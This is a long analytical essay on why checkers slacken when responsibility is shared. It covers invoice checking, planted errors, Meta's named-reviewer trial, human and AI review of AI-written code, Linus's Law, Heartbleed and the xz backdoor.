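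Participants were to receive feedback only after the session, so only the expectation of it could have affected their monitoring. The result helps answer a question the intercom experiment left open, whether people skip a check because they are anonymous or because they think someone else will do it. Participants who expected feedback kept checking even though a partner could catch what they missed, so having a backup was not enough to make people ease off. In the Collective Effort Model, a personal score gives effort a direct result, because a failure counts towards the score even if the partner also finds it.

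The evidence has two weaknesses. The similarity between people who expected feedback and people working alone could be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that pairs outperformed solo participants only when the pairs expected feedback. The promise of feedback also combined several possible incentives. Participants expected the experimenter to know their scores and expected to learn the scores themselves, and they may have hoped to see how they compared with their partners. If Harkins is right about self-evaluation, learning their scores privately might have been enough.

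### What a signature shows

Many employers require checkers to sign for their work, but few tell them it will be scored. A signature shows who is responsible for an item but not what that person examined. It also provides no standard for judging the check, so nobody can evaluate the signer until an error comes to light.

Signed records can take a long time to show that a checker isn't looking. Suppose an accounts clerk signs 100 invoices a day without opening any. If a colleague also checks them and catches nine errors in ten, about one wrong payment goes out every ten weeks. If suppliers point out half of the wrong payments, the firm has reason to question her signature about once every 20 weeks. By then she has signed 10,000 invoices unread, and her colleague's name is on the wrong payment too. With the same colleague, a clerk who opened every invoice and caught 95% of the errors would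 let a wrong payment through about once in four years. The firm's records would eventually show the difference between the two clerks, but too late to change how the first one works.

The evidence on signatures is indirect. The first checkers in Cymek's open image search, whose marks a colleague would see, did not loaf. But a mark on an image shows the next person where someone looked and what they found, which initials on a form don't. The interviews with hospital staff that Cymek cites are closer to ordinary sign-off. They suggest that double-checking medicine doses can weaken each person's sense of responsibility and that staff neglect the second check when they are short of time. The lawyers who signed filings with invented citations did not read them, even though their licences were at stake.

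A signature would show more if the signer had to state what she did, for example that she opened the scanned invoice and compared the total with the payment record. Some people who would initial a page unread wouldn't sign a false statement. The statement would also tell her colleague which checks remained, while bare initials allow the colleague to suppose that she has checked everything. Nobody seems to have tested such statements against plain signatures. In its trial with code reviewers, Meta instead named one person for each review.

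### Logs of what people opened and how long they took

A log of the sources each person opened is closer to a record of checking. But the computer in the Berlin control room logged this for every participant, and the pairs who expected only a team evaluation still loafed. So collecting a log is probably not enough, and checkers need to expect that someone will use it to judge them individually.

A log can also record that a person opened the right source, but not whether she took it in. For example, the students uncovered almost all of each circuit board and still overlooked defects that the robot had missed.

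Showing people what they have skipped may not help much either. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes earlier attempts that used an eye tracker to show searchers in real time which parts of a display they hadn't looked at yet. The searchers did not search more thoroughly, and rare targets remained as hard to find as before. A list of unopened invoices might work better, because a clerk can deal with each item in one click, but it wouldn't show whether she had read the invoices she opened.

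In another experiment in the same paper, filming people during a search improved their detection overall but did not reduce the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. An employer who starts tracking checkers might therefore see some improvement without solving the problem of missed rare errors.

Time spent is a weaker measure than a log of opened sources. Cymek could rely on search times partly because her participants had little reason to pad them. A checker who takes a long time may be reading closely or daydreaming, but a very short time can reveal skipped checks. If comparing two amounts takes at least five seconds, someone who approves 100 invoices in three minutes can't have compared them all. Time records are therefore best for finding people who obviously did not check, and they shouldn't be used to rank the rest.

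### Planted errors

Cymek could promise individual feedback because she knew the right answer to every message. An employer normally doesn't know in advance which invoices are wrong. Airports deal with this problem through threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the method also gives screeners frequent feedback, which they would otherwise lack because real threats rarely appear. A screener who spots a planted threat learns at once that it was not real. Airports use the method to measure screeners' performance too. In the United States, a screener whose monthly performance falls below a set standard has to take remedial training.

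Research cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that airports that adopted the system detected more threats than airports that did not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. This evidence is limited because the airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are classified.

The paper's own experiments are more controlled but used letters instead of luggage. In the first, 102 students searched for a T among L shapes, and one display in ten contained one. They found more of these rare Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 displays with planted Ts and circled the T in red after each answer. Planting targets in a single burst halfway through, as Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had done, helped about as much. False alarms were rare either way.

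The second experiment had two rare targets, T and O. The more often one of them appeared in the planted displays, the more people's detection of it improved. When all the planted targets were of one kind, people got no better at finding the other.

Eye tracking in the third experiment helps explain why. Detection rose from 68% in ordinary blocks to about 76% in blocks with planted targets. But in displays without a target, people looked at about the same number of letters in both kinds of block, roughly 17 of the 24. They had learned where to look, and tended to start with the letters that resembled the commonly planted target. A log of how much each person examined would therefore not have shown the improvement.

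In the last experiment, some people received feedback on the planted displays and others did not. Planting targets helped both groups. The feedback group found 75% of the targets overall, compared with 68% for the others, and the researchers conclude that feedback is beneficial. But feedback came only in the blocks with planted targets, and the group's advantage in those blocks did not differ reliably from its advantage in the blocks without them. The feedback group may simply have contained better searchers, so the experiment is weak evidence for feedback, though it is good evidence for planting targets.

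Everyone in these experiments searched alone, so the results can't show whether planted errors reduce loafing. They do show that people find rare errors more easily when similar ones have turned up recently, a benefit that doesn't depend on evaluation. Planted errors could help a pair both by reducing loafing and by making real errors easier to find.

Suppose the firm plants one error in every 100 invoices. A clerk who checks 2,000 invoices a month meets 20 planted errors, and if she catches 14, her score is 70%. With so few errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 86%. If she still scored 70% after five months and 100 planted errors, the range would narrow to about 60% to 78%. One month's score is therefore useful as feedback but too unreliable to justify punishing anyone.

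The firm can use the same planted errors to find out why a pair misses things. Suppose two clerks who check blind each miss 30 of the same 100 planted errors. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss about nine of them. If both miss 20, the correlation is about 0.5 and they share blind spots, which more effort may not fix. The firm could also tell each clerk that certain batches are hers alone. If she catches 85% of the planted errors in those batches and 70% in the shared ones, sharing has lowered her performance. This method lets an organisation that has always used two checkers measure a solo catch rate without giving up its second checker.

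Planted errors test clerks only on the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. If one invoice in 500 has a real error and one in 100 has a planted one, five of every six errors a clerk sees are planted, and she will learn to look for those. If nobody plants an invoice with a missing second page, both clerks could score well while the firm keeps overpaying on real invoices with that error.

| Record kept for each checker | What it shows | How she could satisfy it without checking properly |
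|---|---|---|
| Signature | She accepts responsibility for the item | Sign without reading |
| Log of opened sources | The evidence was on her screen | Open the source and not read it |
| Time spent | The item was open for a while | Leave it open and do something else |
| Planted errors | How many errors of the planted kinds she catches | Learn to recognise the planted ones |

### How tracking can go wrong

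A checker who knows that her employer will count her misses has a reason to flag anything doubtful. Suppose she catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct items. If she lowers her threshold for flagging until she catches 85% of errors, but is no better or worse at telling errors from correct items, she will wrongly flag about 13%. Among 1,000 invoices with 20 errors, she catches 17 errors instead of 14, but her false flags rise from 49 to about 126. If each false flag costs ten euros to resolve, the extra caution costs about 770 euros. That is worthwhile only if a wrong payment costs more than about 257 euros.

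The first checkers in Cymek's open image search may have behaved a little like this. They raised more than twice as many false alarms as people working alone, though some of the extra false alarms may have come from searching longer and looking at more doubtful patches. False alarms did not rise in the experiments with planted letters, but a person who looks straight at a T can usually tell that it isn't an L. An employer can discourage defensive flagging by scoring false flags as well as misses.

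Being identifiable can also make people worse at hard tasks. In 1985 Jackson and Williams had people work through computer mazes beside a partner, and either pooled the two partners' scores or kept them separate. People did better on simple mazes when their own scores were identifiable, but better on difficult ones when the scores were pooled, probably because they felt less anxious. Comparing two amounts on an invoice is like a simple maze, whereas deciding whether an unusual contract clause is a mistake may be more like a difficult one. Tracking each checker's work is therefore likely to help most with the errors that any careful person would find, which are also the errors where loafing does the most harm.

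People can also learn to produce a record that looks good without doing the checking. A clerk can leave an invoice open while she answers email, or click on every source without reading any. Catching planted errors is harder to fake, but a clerk who recognises one can tell her colleague. Blind checking with separate scores gives her less reason to help him, though colleagues who like each other may still do so.

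Tracking has drawbacks even if nobody cheats. Someone has to design the planted errors and make sure none gets through. If both clerks miss a planted overpayment, the software has to stop it before it reaches the bank, and an invented case planted in a legal brief would be a serious risk if nobody removed it before filing. Staff may also resent being tested, and Shepperd's account of loafing suggests that making a task more unpleasant gives people another reason to withhold effort. If self-evaluation and group evaluation are enough to restore effort, a firm could reduce the resentment by showing each clerk her own score privately and giving managers only the pair's total. Harkins's results make this promising, but they come from short laboratory tasks in which nobody's job depended on the score.

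Participants in Cymek's monitoring experiments were promised feedback for only one session, so they couldn't learn whether their scores had consequences. A clerk who is scored every month will learn this, and she may stop caring about the score if nobody ever mentions it. If it affects her pay, she has more reason to game it. Airport screeners get feedback throughout their careers, so they would be a better group for studying whether the effect lasts, but researchers can't freely use the data.

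Laboratory experiments may also underestimate how much lost effort there is to restore. In Robohub's *do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Linda Onnasch, one of the researchers behind the circuit-board experiment, says that people tend to lose much more motivation in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback than they did in her 90-minute session. Loafing is also hard to simulate in a laboratory, according to the article, because participants know that someone is watching them. Even the Berlin participants who expected only a team evaluation had a researcher nearby. Two clerks whose work nobody ever inspects have less reason to try than those participants, and may be closer to the students in 1981 who thought that nobody could measure them.

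## Do named reviewers and extra reviewers improve code review?

Promising individual feedback restored effort in Cymek's monitoring experiments, but few employers can score every checker. Naming the person who has to do each check is easier. Software companies are a good place to study whether this works because their tools record who looked at a piece of work, for how long, and what they wrote about it.

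A programmer who wants to change a shared program edits a separate copy and then opens a pull request, asking colleagues to accept the edits into the main version. The colleagues' examination of the edits is called code review. Reviewers see the added and deleted lines highlighted, along with automated test results, and can comment, ask for changes, accept or reject. Review is meant to catch defects, and it also spreads knowledge of the code.

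At Meta, the author of a change can ask particular people or a whole team to review it. One acceptance is enough for the change to move on to further testing and release, so asking a team of ten may produce only one check. Any second reviewer can usually read the first one's comments, which makes this open sequential checking.

Diffusion of responsibility is likely to delay code review. If ten programmers each leave a pull request to the others, it waits. They can see on its page that nobody has accepted it, so they can assume only that a colleague will review it soon, not that one already has. An invoice, by contrast, gets paid unchecked if two clerks each leave it to the other.

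### Meta's trial

*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports three randomized trials at Meta, the last of which tested whether naming a person shortens that delay. Code authors at Meta sometimes ask a whole team for a review because they have changed code that belongs to people they don't know, and sometimes because any member could do it. The researchers suspected that each team member then thought "someone else will probably review this."

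The trial ran in spring 2023 with 12,500 authors, split evenly into two groups. In one group, requests to a team went out as before. In the other, whenever an author had requested review only from a team, Meta's software also assigned one person, picked at random from the three it ranked highest for that change. The ranking relied mostly on how long each candidate had spent looking at the author's earlier changes and how many reviews the candidate had been assigned, and little on whether the candidate had written the code in question.

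Naming a person as reviewer cut the average time in review by 11.6%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Time in review covers the time a change spends waiting for reviewers or being reviewed, but not the time its author spends reworking it. If naming someone shortened only the wait for the first look, that wait must have fallen by more than 11.6%, because time in review also includes later rounds.

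The researchers also measured how long reviewers had each code change on their screens, as a guardrail, meaning a measure they did not want to worsen. This time would fall if named reviewers rushed or approved changes unread. It did not change significantly (p = 0.37), but Rigby and colleagues give neither the size of the difference nor a margin of error, so a small drop remains possible. Spending the same time also doesn't guarantee the same attention, as the circuit-board inspectors showed.

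One programmer objected that assigning people to these changes would take their time away from other changes. The researchers checked the changes that already had a named reviewer and found no significant slowdown. They don't report whether team-only requests from the comparison group slowed down, though those seem the most likely to have done so. The same programmers could receive requests from both groups of authors, so a named reviewer might have handled her own assignments before the team's other requests. If so, the trial would overstate the gain from naming a reviewer on every request, which Meta later did.

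It is also unclear why naming someone worked. The software made one person responsible for each change, which is the remedy for diffusion of responsibility. But it also chose someone likely to know the author's work and sent that person an individual request instead of a group message. Teams might have reviewed changes faster because the right member noticed them sooner. Assigning a random team member would have shown how much the choice of person mattered.

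The trial measured speed and not defects caught, so nobody knows whether the named reviewers found more or fewer bugs than the volunteers they replaced. Volunteers may pick up changes they understand, while named reviewers may accept a review because they have to. Programmers use "LGTM", short for "looks good to me", for an approval with no sign of thought behind it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research by Doğan and Tüzün that traces some of these approvals to reviewers who are too busy to review but can't decline the request. Reviewers at Meta can resign from a review, which may have limited such approvals.

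Meta could have measured defects by counting how many of each group's changes needed repair within a year. The researchers would have had to plan this in advance, because the company usually keeps an experiment's raw data for 90 days and never for more than six months.

### How many reviewers are enough

Naming one reviewer settles who will check, but a company might still want a second. In open-source projects, a review request has one or two reviewers on average, according to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021). Companies once inspected large, finished pieces of software, whereas programmers now review each small change as it arrives. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) summarises Peter Rigby and Christian Bird's 2013 research on the newer practice as showing that reviews now tend to involve few people,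 brief discussion and quick approval.

The number of reviewers is small partly because the changes are small. One person can read thirty changed lines in full, so a second reader has less to add than she would with thirty thousand. Changes also arrive constantly, and every additional reviewer has to interrupt her own programming each time.

Inviting more people doesn't reliably bring more reviews. *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018) reports that in 16% to 66% of patches (some projects' term for pull requests), at least one invited reviewer never responded. The more people an author invited, the more failed to respond. The researchers suggest that people may not review a patch because many others could, which would be diffusion of responsibility.

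But larger groups would have more people who don't respond even if nobody cared how many others were invited. If everyone ignored one invitation in five regardless of group size, at least one person would fail to respond to 20% of patches with one invited reviewer, 36% with two and 67% with five. There would be diffusion of responsibility only if each person became less likely to respond as the group grew. Some people may also have sensibly skipped a patch because a colleague with the same expertise had already reviewed it.

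The evidence on defects is thinner and harder to interpret. The same 2018 paper cites a 2015 study by Kononenko and others that linked the number of invited reviewers to the number of defects, and advises against inviting many. That advice doesn't follow from the link. A developer may invite one person to review a spelling correction and four to review a new payment system, and the payment system will have more bugs even if all four review it well. To find out whether extra reviewers help, a company would have to decide at random how many people to invite.

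Other research suggests that participation matters. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which the share of changes reviewed, how much reviewers participated, and their expertise were all associated with the quality of the released software. These are associations too, and well-run projects may review more thoroughly while also doing other things that improve quality.

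If the goal is to catch more bugs, the choice of reviewer may matter more than the number of reviewers. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* identifies familiarity with the code as one of the strongest influences on review quality. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird found that reviewers struggled most with understanding the change. A second reviewer therefore helps mainly if she knows something the first doesn't.

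### Code that an AI agent wrote

Programmers increasingly hand whole tasks to coding agents, AI systems that can edit a program and open a pull request themselves. Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests that agents opened in popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

| What happened to the agents' pull requests | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 20,621 | 61% |
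| Review by AI agents only | 7,625 | 23% |
| Review by people and agents | 4,034 | 12% |
| Review by people only | 1,316 | 4% |

People visibly took part in reviewing only 16% of these pull requests. People may also have reviewed some of the others, because the researchers counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed even if someone had approved it.

Duma and colleagues compared pull requests by agents and by people within the same projects. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones, so the figures don't show that people neglect code because an agent wrote it. The researchers did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so there could still be a difference in how often people review agent and human changes that are similar in those respects.

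People's behavior in those reviews differed more. When a person had written the code, 94% of the human comments were ordinary review comments, a category that includes remarks such as "thanks". When an agent had written it, 66% were ordinary review comments and another 26% were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed test. Someone who gives an agent instructions may have found the problem by reading the code, or may only be passing on a test result. Counting human comments therefore overstates how many people examined the code.

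AI agents have also become common reviewers of human work. Of the human-written pull requests in these projects that got any review, 53% were reviewed only by agents. An agent doesn't get bored or wait for a colleague to go first, but it may overlook the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code if both use the same kind of model. Duma and colleagues did not measure how many defects either kind of reviewer caught.

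### One company's reviewers

Open-source projects depend heavily on volunteers, who can ignore a review request, whereas in a company reviewing is part of the job. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

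The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. Over the study, the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Throughout the study, people approved about half of the pull requests without comment.

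These are shares of a growing total, so they can mislead about how much work people did. If the starting shares describe early 2025, the number of pull requests in each group changed roughly as follows.

| Pull requests | Change in number | Change per reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.1 times as many | about twice as many |
| With a human review | 2.4 times as many | 1.6 times as many |
| With a human comment | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 times as many |
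| Approved by a person without comment | 3.1 times as many | about twice as many |
| Without any human review | 9 times as many | 6 times as many |

Each reviewer handled more pull requests than before but commented on about as many, and nearly all of the additional reviews were silent approvals. He and colleagues' own count for the typical reviewer shows the same pattern, with about three commented reviews a month throughout and roughly twice as many silent approvals.

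The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so a reviewer reading every new line as carefully as before would have had three to four times as much to read. Someone who keeps writing the same number of comments under that load could be working as hard as she can.

The company's records show no sudden loss of quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature there. But these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain, and the share of changes undone would also fall if the number of harmless changes rose. The AI reviewers may also have caught what people no longer looked for, or the lost human comments may have been more about style than bugs. He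 and colleagues claim only that quality didn't collapse.

### Who pays for the reading

Code that is easy to produce shifts work from the people who submit it to the people who review it. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 78% reported that they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. When asked about low-effort AI submissions from newcomers, 61% called them a problem and 26% a major one. One respondent complained of a submission that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

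Many respondents refuse to do work they think the author should have done. Two thirds wait until the automated tests pass before they review an AI-written pull request, and 65% are likely to postpone or skip one with a vague or generic description. Of the 128 respondents who explained how the author's effort affected their own, 57% said they gave more time and explanation to people who had visibly worked on the change. This resembles the sucker effect, with the author as the slacking partner. Reviewers who hold back in this way know that the check is their job, but they think the author has left them part of his work too.

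The surveyed reviewers also look for a particular person who will answer for the code. Before starting a review, 42% want evidence that a known human will maintain it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same survey, reports that 29% said unclear ownership would make them pause the review of an AI-written change, compared with 15% for a human-written one. Meta's software named a reviewer, while these reviewers want a named author. Naming either one could stop authors and reviewers from relying on each other, as the lawyers did when they signed briefs that a colleague had written with AI.

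Respondents also say they check AI-written code more strictly. In the same paper, 44% would withhold approval if they still had doubts about an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. This seems to contradict He and colleagues' records, in which silent approvals increased as AI wrote more of the code. The settings differ, since many respondents reviewed strangers' work in open-source projects, while the company's developers reviewed their colleagues' work. But people's accounts of their own checking may be unreliable, and the 239 respondents chose to answer a survey on the subject.

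### Shared responsibility or too little time

Diffusion of responsibility could explain why reviewers approve pull requests without comment or leave them unreviewed, since they may relax when an AI or a colleague is also looking. A lack of time could also explain both. Each explanation has some support.

He and colleagues' records fit a lack of time better than diffusion of responsibility, because people kept up their commented reviews while the load doubled. If diffusion were the only cause, each person would have reviewed less once others shared the work, but these people reviewed more. The records don't rule out diffusion, though, because AI review spread through the company in the same months that the workload grew. A reviewer who approved a change without comment might have lacked time to read it or might have seen that the AI had no objections.

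People also approve things without reading them when there is no colleague to rely on. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, which ask for permission before steps such as running a command or opening a file. Of those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% still often approve at least one kind of action without looking closely. Diffusion among colleagues can't be the reason, but these developers may trust the agent or be tired of its requests.

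In winter 2023, a few months before testing named reviewers, Rigby and colleagues at Meta tested whether spreading the work more evenly would speed up reviews. Their software moved busy people down the list of recommended reviewers for 14,000 authors and left the order unchanged for another 14,000. The top recommended reviewer's workload fell by about 18%, but time in review did not change significantly. In the later trial, naming one reviewer shortened reviews, even though it gave nobody more time to review.

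When reviews of some changes at Meta got faster, the researchers found no slowdown in other individually assigned reviews. This suggests that programmers had time for these changes but had each left them to the rest of the team. However, they might have taken the time from writing code, which the researchers did not measure. The workload trial was also a weak test, because programmers often chose someone who knew the code better over the less busy person at the top of the list. A similar change at Microsoft had shortened reviews by 14% to 21%.

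Both explanations may be right at different companies. Meta ran its trials in 2023, before agents wrote much code. If a company's reviewers now have twice as many pull requests, they may have no spare attention to redirect.

The company that He and colleagues studied may already have some of the data needed to tell the explanations apart, such as how many other requests were waiting for the reviewer at each review, whether an AI had already commented, and how many colleagues had the same request. If lack of time is the problem, the same person should comment less when her queue is long, whether or not anyone else has looked. If diffusion of responsibility is the problem, she should comment less on changes that an AI or a colleague has also reviewed, even when her queue is short. The most useful data would come from months when AI reviewed only some of the pull requests, because changes with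 and without an AI review could then be compared.

An experiment would be more reliable than such records, because the company may have turned on AI review first in projects with simpler code. For a random half of pull requests, the software could hide the AI's comments until a person had submitted a review. It could separately vary whether the request went to one named person or to several. Researchers would then need to trace later bugs to the changes that introduced them, so they could compare the defects each arrangement let through as well as its speed.

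What the company should do depends on whether its reviewers are relying on the AI's comments or are overloaded. Hiding the comments would help reviewers who rely on them, but would only add to the work of people who already can't keep up. Overloaded reviewers need fewer or smaller pull requests, or authors who test and explain their changes before asking anyone to read them. Naming a single reviewer could backfire in an overloaded team, because it would get each change approved sooner, perhaps by someone too busy to read it.

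## Do many readers make open-source software secure?

Companies ask reviewers to check code, but open-source projects also publish their code for anyone to read and copy, and rely partly on strangers to examine it unasked. Nobody records what these strangers read. Supporters have still treated the large number of potential readers as a reason to trust the software. The Linux company Red Hat, for example, commissioned a paper with a section called "Strength in Numbers". Microsoft, a competitor of open-source firms, quotes the paper in its post *Linus's Law aka "Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow"*.

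### Raymond's claim

The argument comes from Eric Raymond's *Release Early, Release Often*, an account of how Linus Torvalds developed the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In the early 1990s Torvalds sometimes released a new kernel more than once a day, and users reported problems and sent fixes. Raymond concluded that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and called this Linus's Law.

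Raymond argues that people differ in their tools, habits and uses of a program, so a large and varied crowd is more likely to include someone who finds a given bug easy. Suppose one programmer in a hundred would recognise a particular flaw. By the redundancy formula, ten readers would catch it about 10% of the time, a hundred readers 63% and three hundred 95%. The readers also don't need to coordinate much, and frequent releases stop them from wasting time on bugs that someone has already fixed.

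The argument is weaker for security than for ordinary bugs. Many people in Raymond's crowd find problems by running the program. Users notice a crash, but a security flaw may cause no trouble until an attacker uses it, so someone usually has to look for it. Raymond's evidence was that Linux ran for months or years without collapsing. This suggests that people were finding the bugs that cause crashes, but it is weak evidence that they were finding flaws that leave the system running normally.

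*Increased security through open source* (2008) argues that open source improves security because users can hire experts of their choice to examine the code, and different users are likely to find different bugs. It also cites evidence that fixes come out almost twice as fast for open-source software as for closed software. But a later comparison, *Is open source security a myth*, found no significant difference between the two in vulnerability disclosure or in vendors' patching.

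### People who could read the code and people who do

The security benefit depends on how many people actually read the code, which is much harder to count than how many could. The kernel developer Paul McKenney writes in *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) that he posted a first attempt at a change and received so many rounds of criticism that he wasn't sure he ever got to test it. He still advises programmers to ask how many people will look at their code, and how many of them are clever and experienced enough to find the bugs.

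New changes to a famous project probably get the most attention, and nobody has a particular reason to open a file that has worked for ten years. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) describes a software security meeting where participants discussed a project with 100 maintainers, the people who look after the code and decide what goes into it. Some of the other 99 should be looking at what each maintainer writes, but one participant said that nobody really was. This is one person's opinion, but it describes a situation in which each maintainer could assume that another had read the code.

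### More developers, more known flaws

In 2009 the software engineering researchers Meneely and Williams tested Linus's Law on the kernel of a commercial version of Linux. They counted how many developers had changed each file and checked which files later needed a security fix. According to *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* (2022), files that nine or more developers had changed were sixteen times as likely to have a vulnerability as the others.

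Meneely and Williams (2010) then added newly discovered Linux vulnerabilities and two more projects, PHP (a programming language) and Wireshark (a network traffic analyser). Meneely's 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, gives the details.

| | Linux kernel | PHP | Wireshark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers in the project | 557 | 84 | 19 |
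| Files studied | 10,454 | 776 | 2,541 |
| Files that later needed a security fix | 284 | 44 | 67 |
| Average developers per file, fixed files | 5.0 | 6 | 6 |
| Average developers per file, other files | 2.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average changes per file, fixed files | 14.2 | 18 | 13 |
| Average changes per file, other files | 4.0 | 2 | 4 |

In the Linux kernel, 44.4% of the files with nine or more developers were vulnerable. Meneely gives 2.9% for the other files, although his totals imply about 2.5%. The gap is large either way, and the other projects show the same pattern.

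These figures count people who changed a file, who are its authors more than its readers. The vulnerable Linux files had also gone through three and a half times as many changes as the others. If every change has the same small chance of introducing a flaw, a file with more changes will collect more flaws however carefully everyone reads it. Code that handles data from strangers is both risky and important, so it may also attract more developers and contain more flaws.

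As Meneely acknowledges, the study also counted only vulnerabilities that somebody had found. If many people know a file, they or the security researchers it attracts are more likely to find its flaws, while a flaw in a neglected file may stay hidden for decades and so go uncounted. Linus's Law could therefore explain part of the association.

Only about 60 files had nine or more developers, and they accounted for 9.5% of the vulnerable files. Even if having too many authors caused every flaw in those files, limiting how many people may edit a file would leave about 90% of the vulnerable files unchanged.

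### More reviewers, more missed flaws

The Chromium project, which develops the code behind Google's Chrome browser, records who reviewed each change, so researchers can count the readers. Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014) analysed 159,254 reviews and 667 vulnerabilities discovered after release in *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*. Files reviewed by more developers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers accounted for file size.

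Reviewers probably didn't introduce the flaws, and the result doesn't show that each looked less carefully because others were looking. Risky code may attract more people, as with the number of invited reviewers, and file size is a poor measure of risk. An invented example shows how much this could distort the comparison. Suppose 100 of a project's 1,000 files are risky, and extra reviewers halve the chance that a flaw survives in any file. The project assigns extra reviewers to 80 of the risky files and 90 of the 900 ordinary ones.

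| Files | Vulnerable with few reviewers | Vulnerable with extra reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Ordinary | 16.2 of 810 (2%) | 0.9 of 90 (1%) |
| All | 20.2 of 830 (2.4%) | 8.9 of 170 (5.2%) |

Files with extra reviewers look twice as dangerous overall, even though the reviewers made every kind of file safer. The Chromium result could have arisen the same way, or the extra reviewers could really have done harm.

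Meneely and colleagues also found that files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. Confounding of the same kind would tend to hide this benefit, because a project is likely to send its riskiest files to reviewers who know about security. This finding is therefore somewhat more persuasive than the one about the number of reviewers, and it fits the more modest version of Raymond's argument, which depends on the crowd including the right person.

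### Looking for flaws that researchers know are there

Experiments avoid the problem of undiscovered flaws because the researchers know in advance which flaws exist. In 2013 Anne Edmundson, David Wagner and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably better at finding them. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that reviewers differed partly in how readily they raised a concern.

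*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) reports an experiment in which 146 people reviewed code that failed to check its input properly, a common and well-understood mistake. Many found the flaw only after the researchers warned them that there was one, and 60 people (41%) missed it even then.

The participants in both experiments worked alone, so social loafing can't explain what they missed. The people who needed a warning could recognise the flaw but hadn't been looking for it, while the sixty apparently couldn't recognise it. Having several readers helps when some of them can't recognise a flaw. If a reader picked at random has a 59% chance of finding it, three such readers will find it 93% of the time. But the 59% comes from readers who had just heard that the code was faulty, and a volunteer who opens a file from a respected project has no such warning.

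### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that much of the internet uses to encrypt its traffic. It could expose passwords and encryption keys, and the monitoring company Netcraft estimated that it affected about half a million secure websites. Robin Seggelmann, a researcher, contributed the faulty code, and a member of the OpenSSL team reviewed it and added it to the program on 31 December 2011. Seggelmann later told reporters that he had left out a check and that the reviewer had apparently not noticed either. The flaw became public on 7 April 2014, about two years after the first release that contained it.

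Millions of people depended on OpenSSL, but very few worked on it. Steve Marquess, who handled the project's money, wrote after the disclosure that it had only one full-time developer and usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. He thought it needed at least half a dozen full-time people.

Neel Mehta of Google's security team and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found the flaw independently within a few weeks of each other. Mehta was auditing OpenSSL's source code, and the engineers were improving their own testing tools. If two groups could find the flaw so soon after they looked closely, a skilled reader could have found it earlier, and it most likely lasted two years because hardly any skilled reader had looked. Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015) reports that Jim Zemlin, the director of the Linux Foundation, said of recent security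 failures at a Linux meeting that year that "the eyeballs weren't really looking".

The later discovery of another serious flaw in OpenSSL supports him. The Japanese researcher Masashi Kikuchi found the flaw, and OpenSSL fixed it in June 2014. It had been in the program since its first release, about 16 years earlier. Kikuchi blamed insufficient review, especially by people experienced in writing this kind of software.

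Only one person is known to have reviewed the Heartbleed code. He might have loafed, since he could have assumed that Seggelmann had tested it, but there is no record of how long he spent on the review. He may instead have read the code carefully and overlooked an omission, which is harder to see than a wrong line.

### The xz backdoor

In February 2024, a new version of xz Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include, contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for an intruder. Someone using the name Jia Tan had put it there after contributing useful changes for more than two years and becoming a co-maintainer. Lasse Collin, who had maintained xz for years as an unpaid hobby, wrote in 2022 that long-term mental health problems limited how much he could do.

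Under the redundancy argument, a second maintainer should make a project safer, but here the second maintainer, Jia Tan, was the attacker. That left Collin as the only other person responsible for reading the changes, and he had brought in Jia Tan because he couldn't keep up. The malicious code was also disguised, so someone reading the project's ordinary source files would probably not have recognised it.

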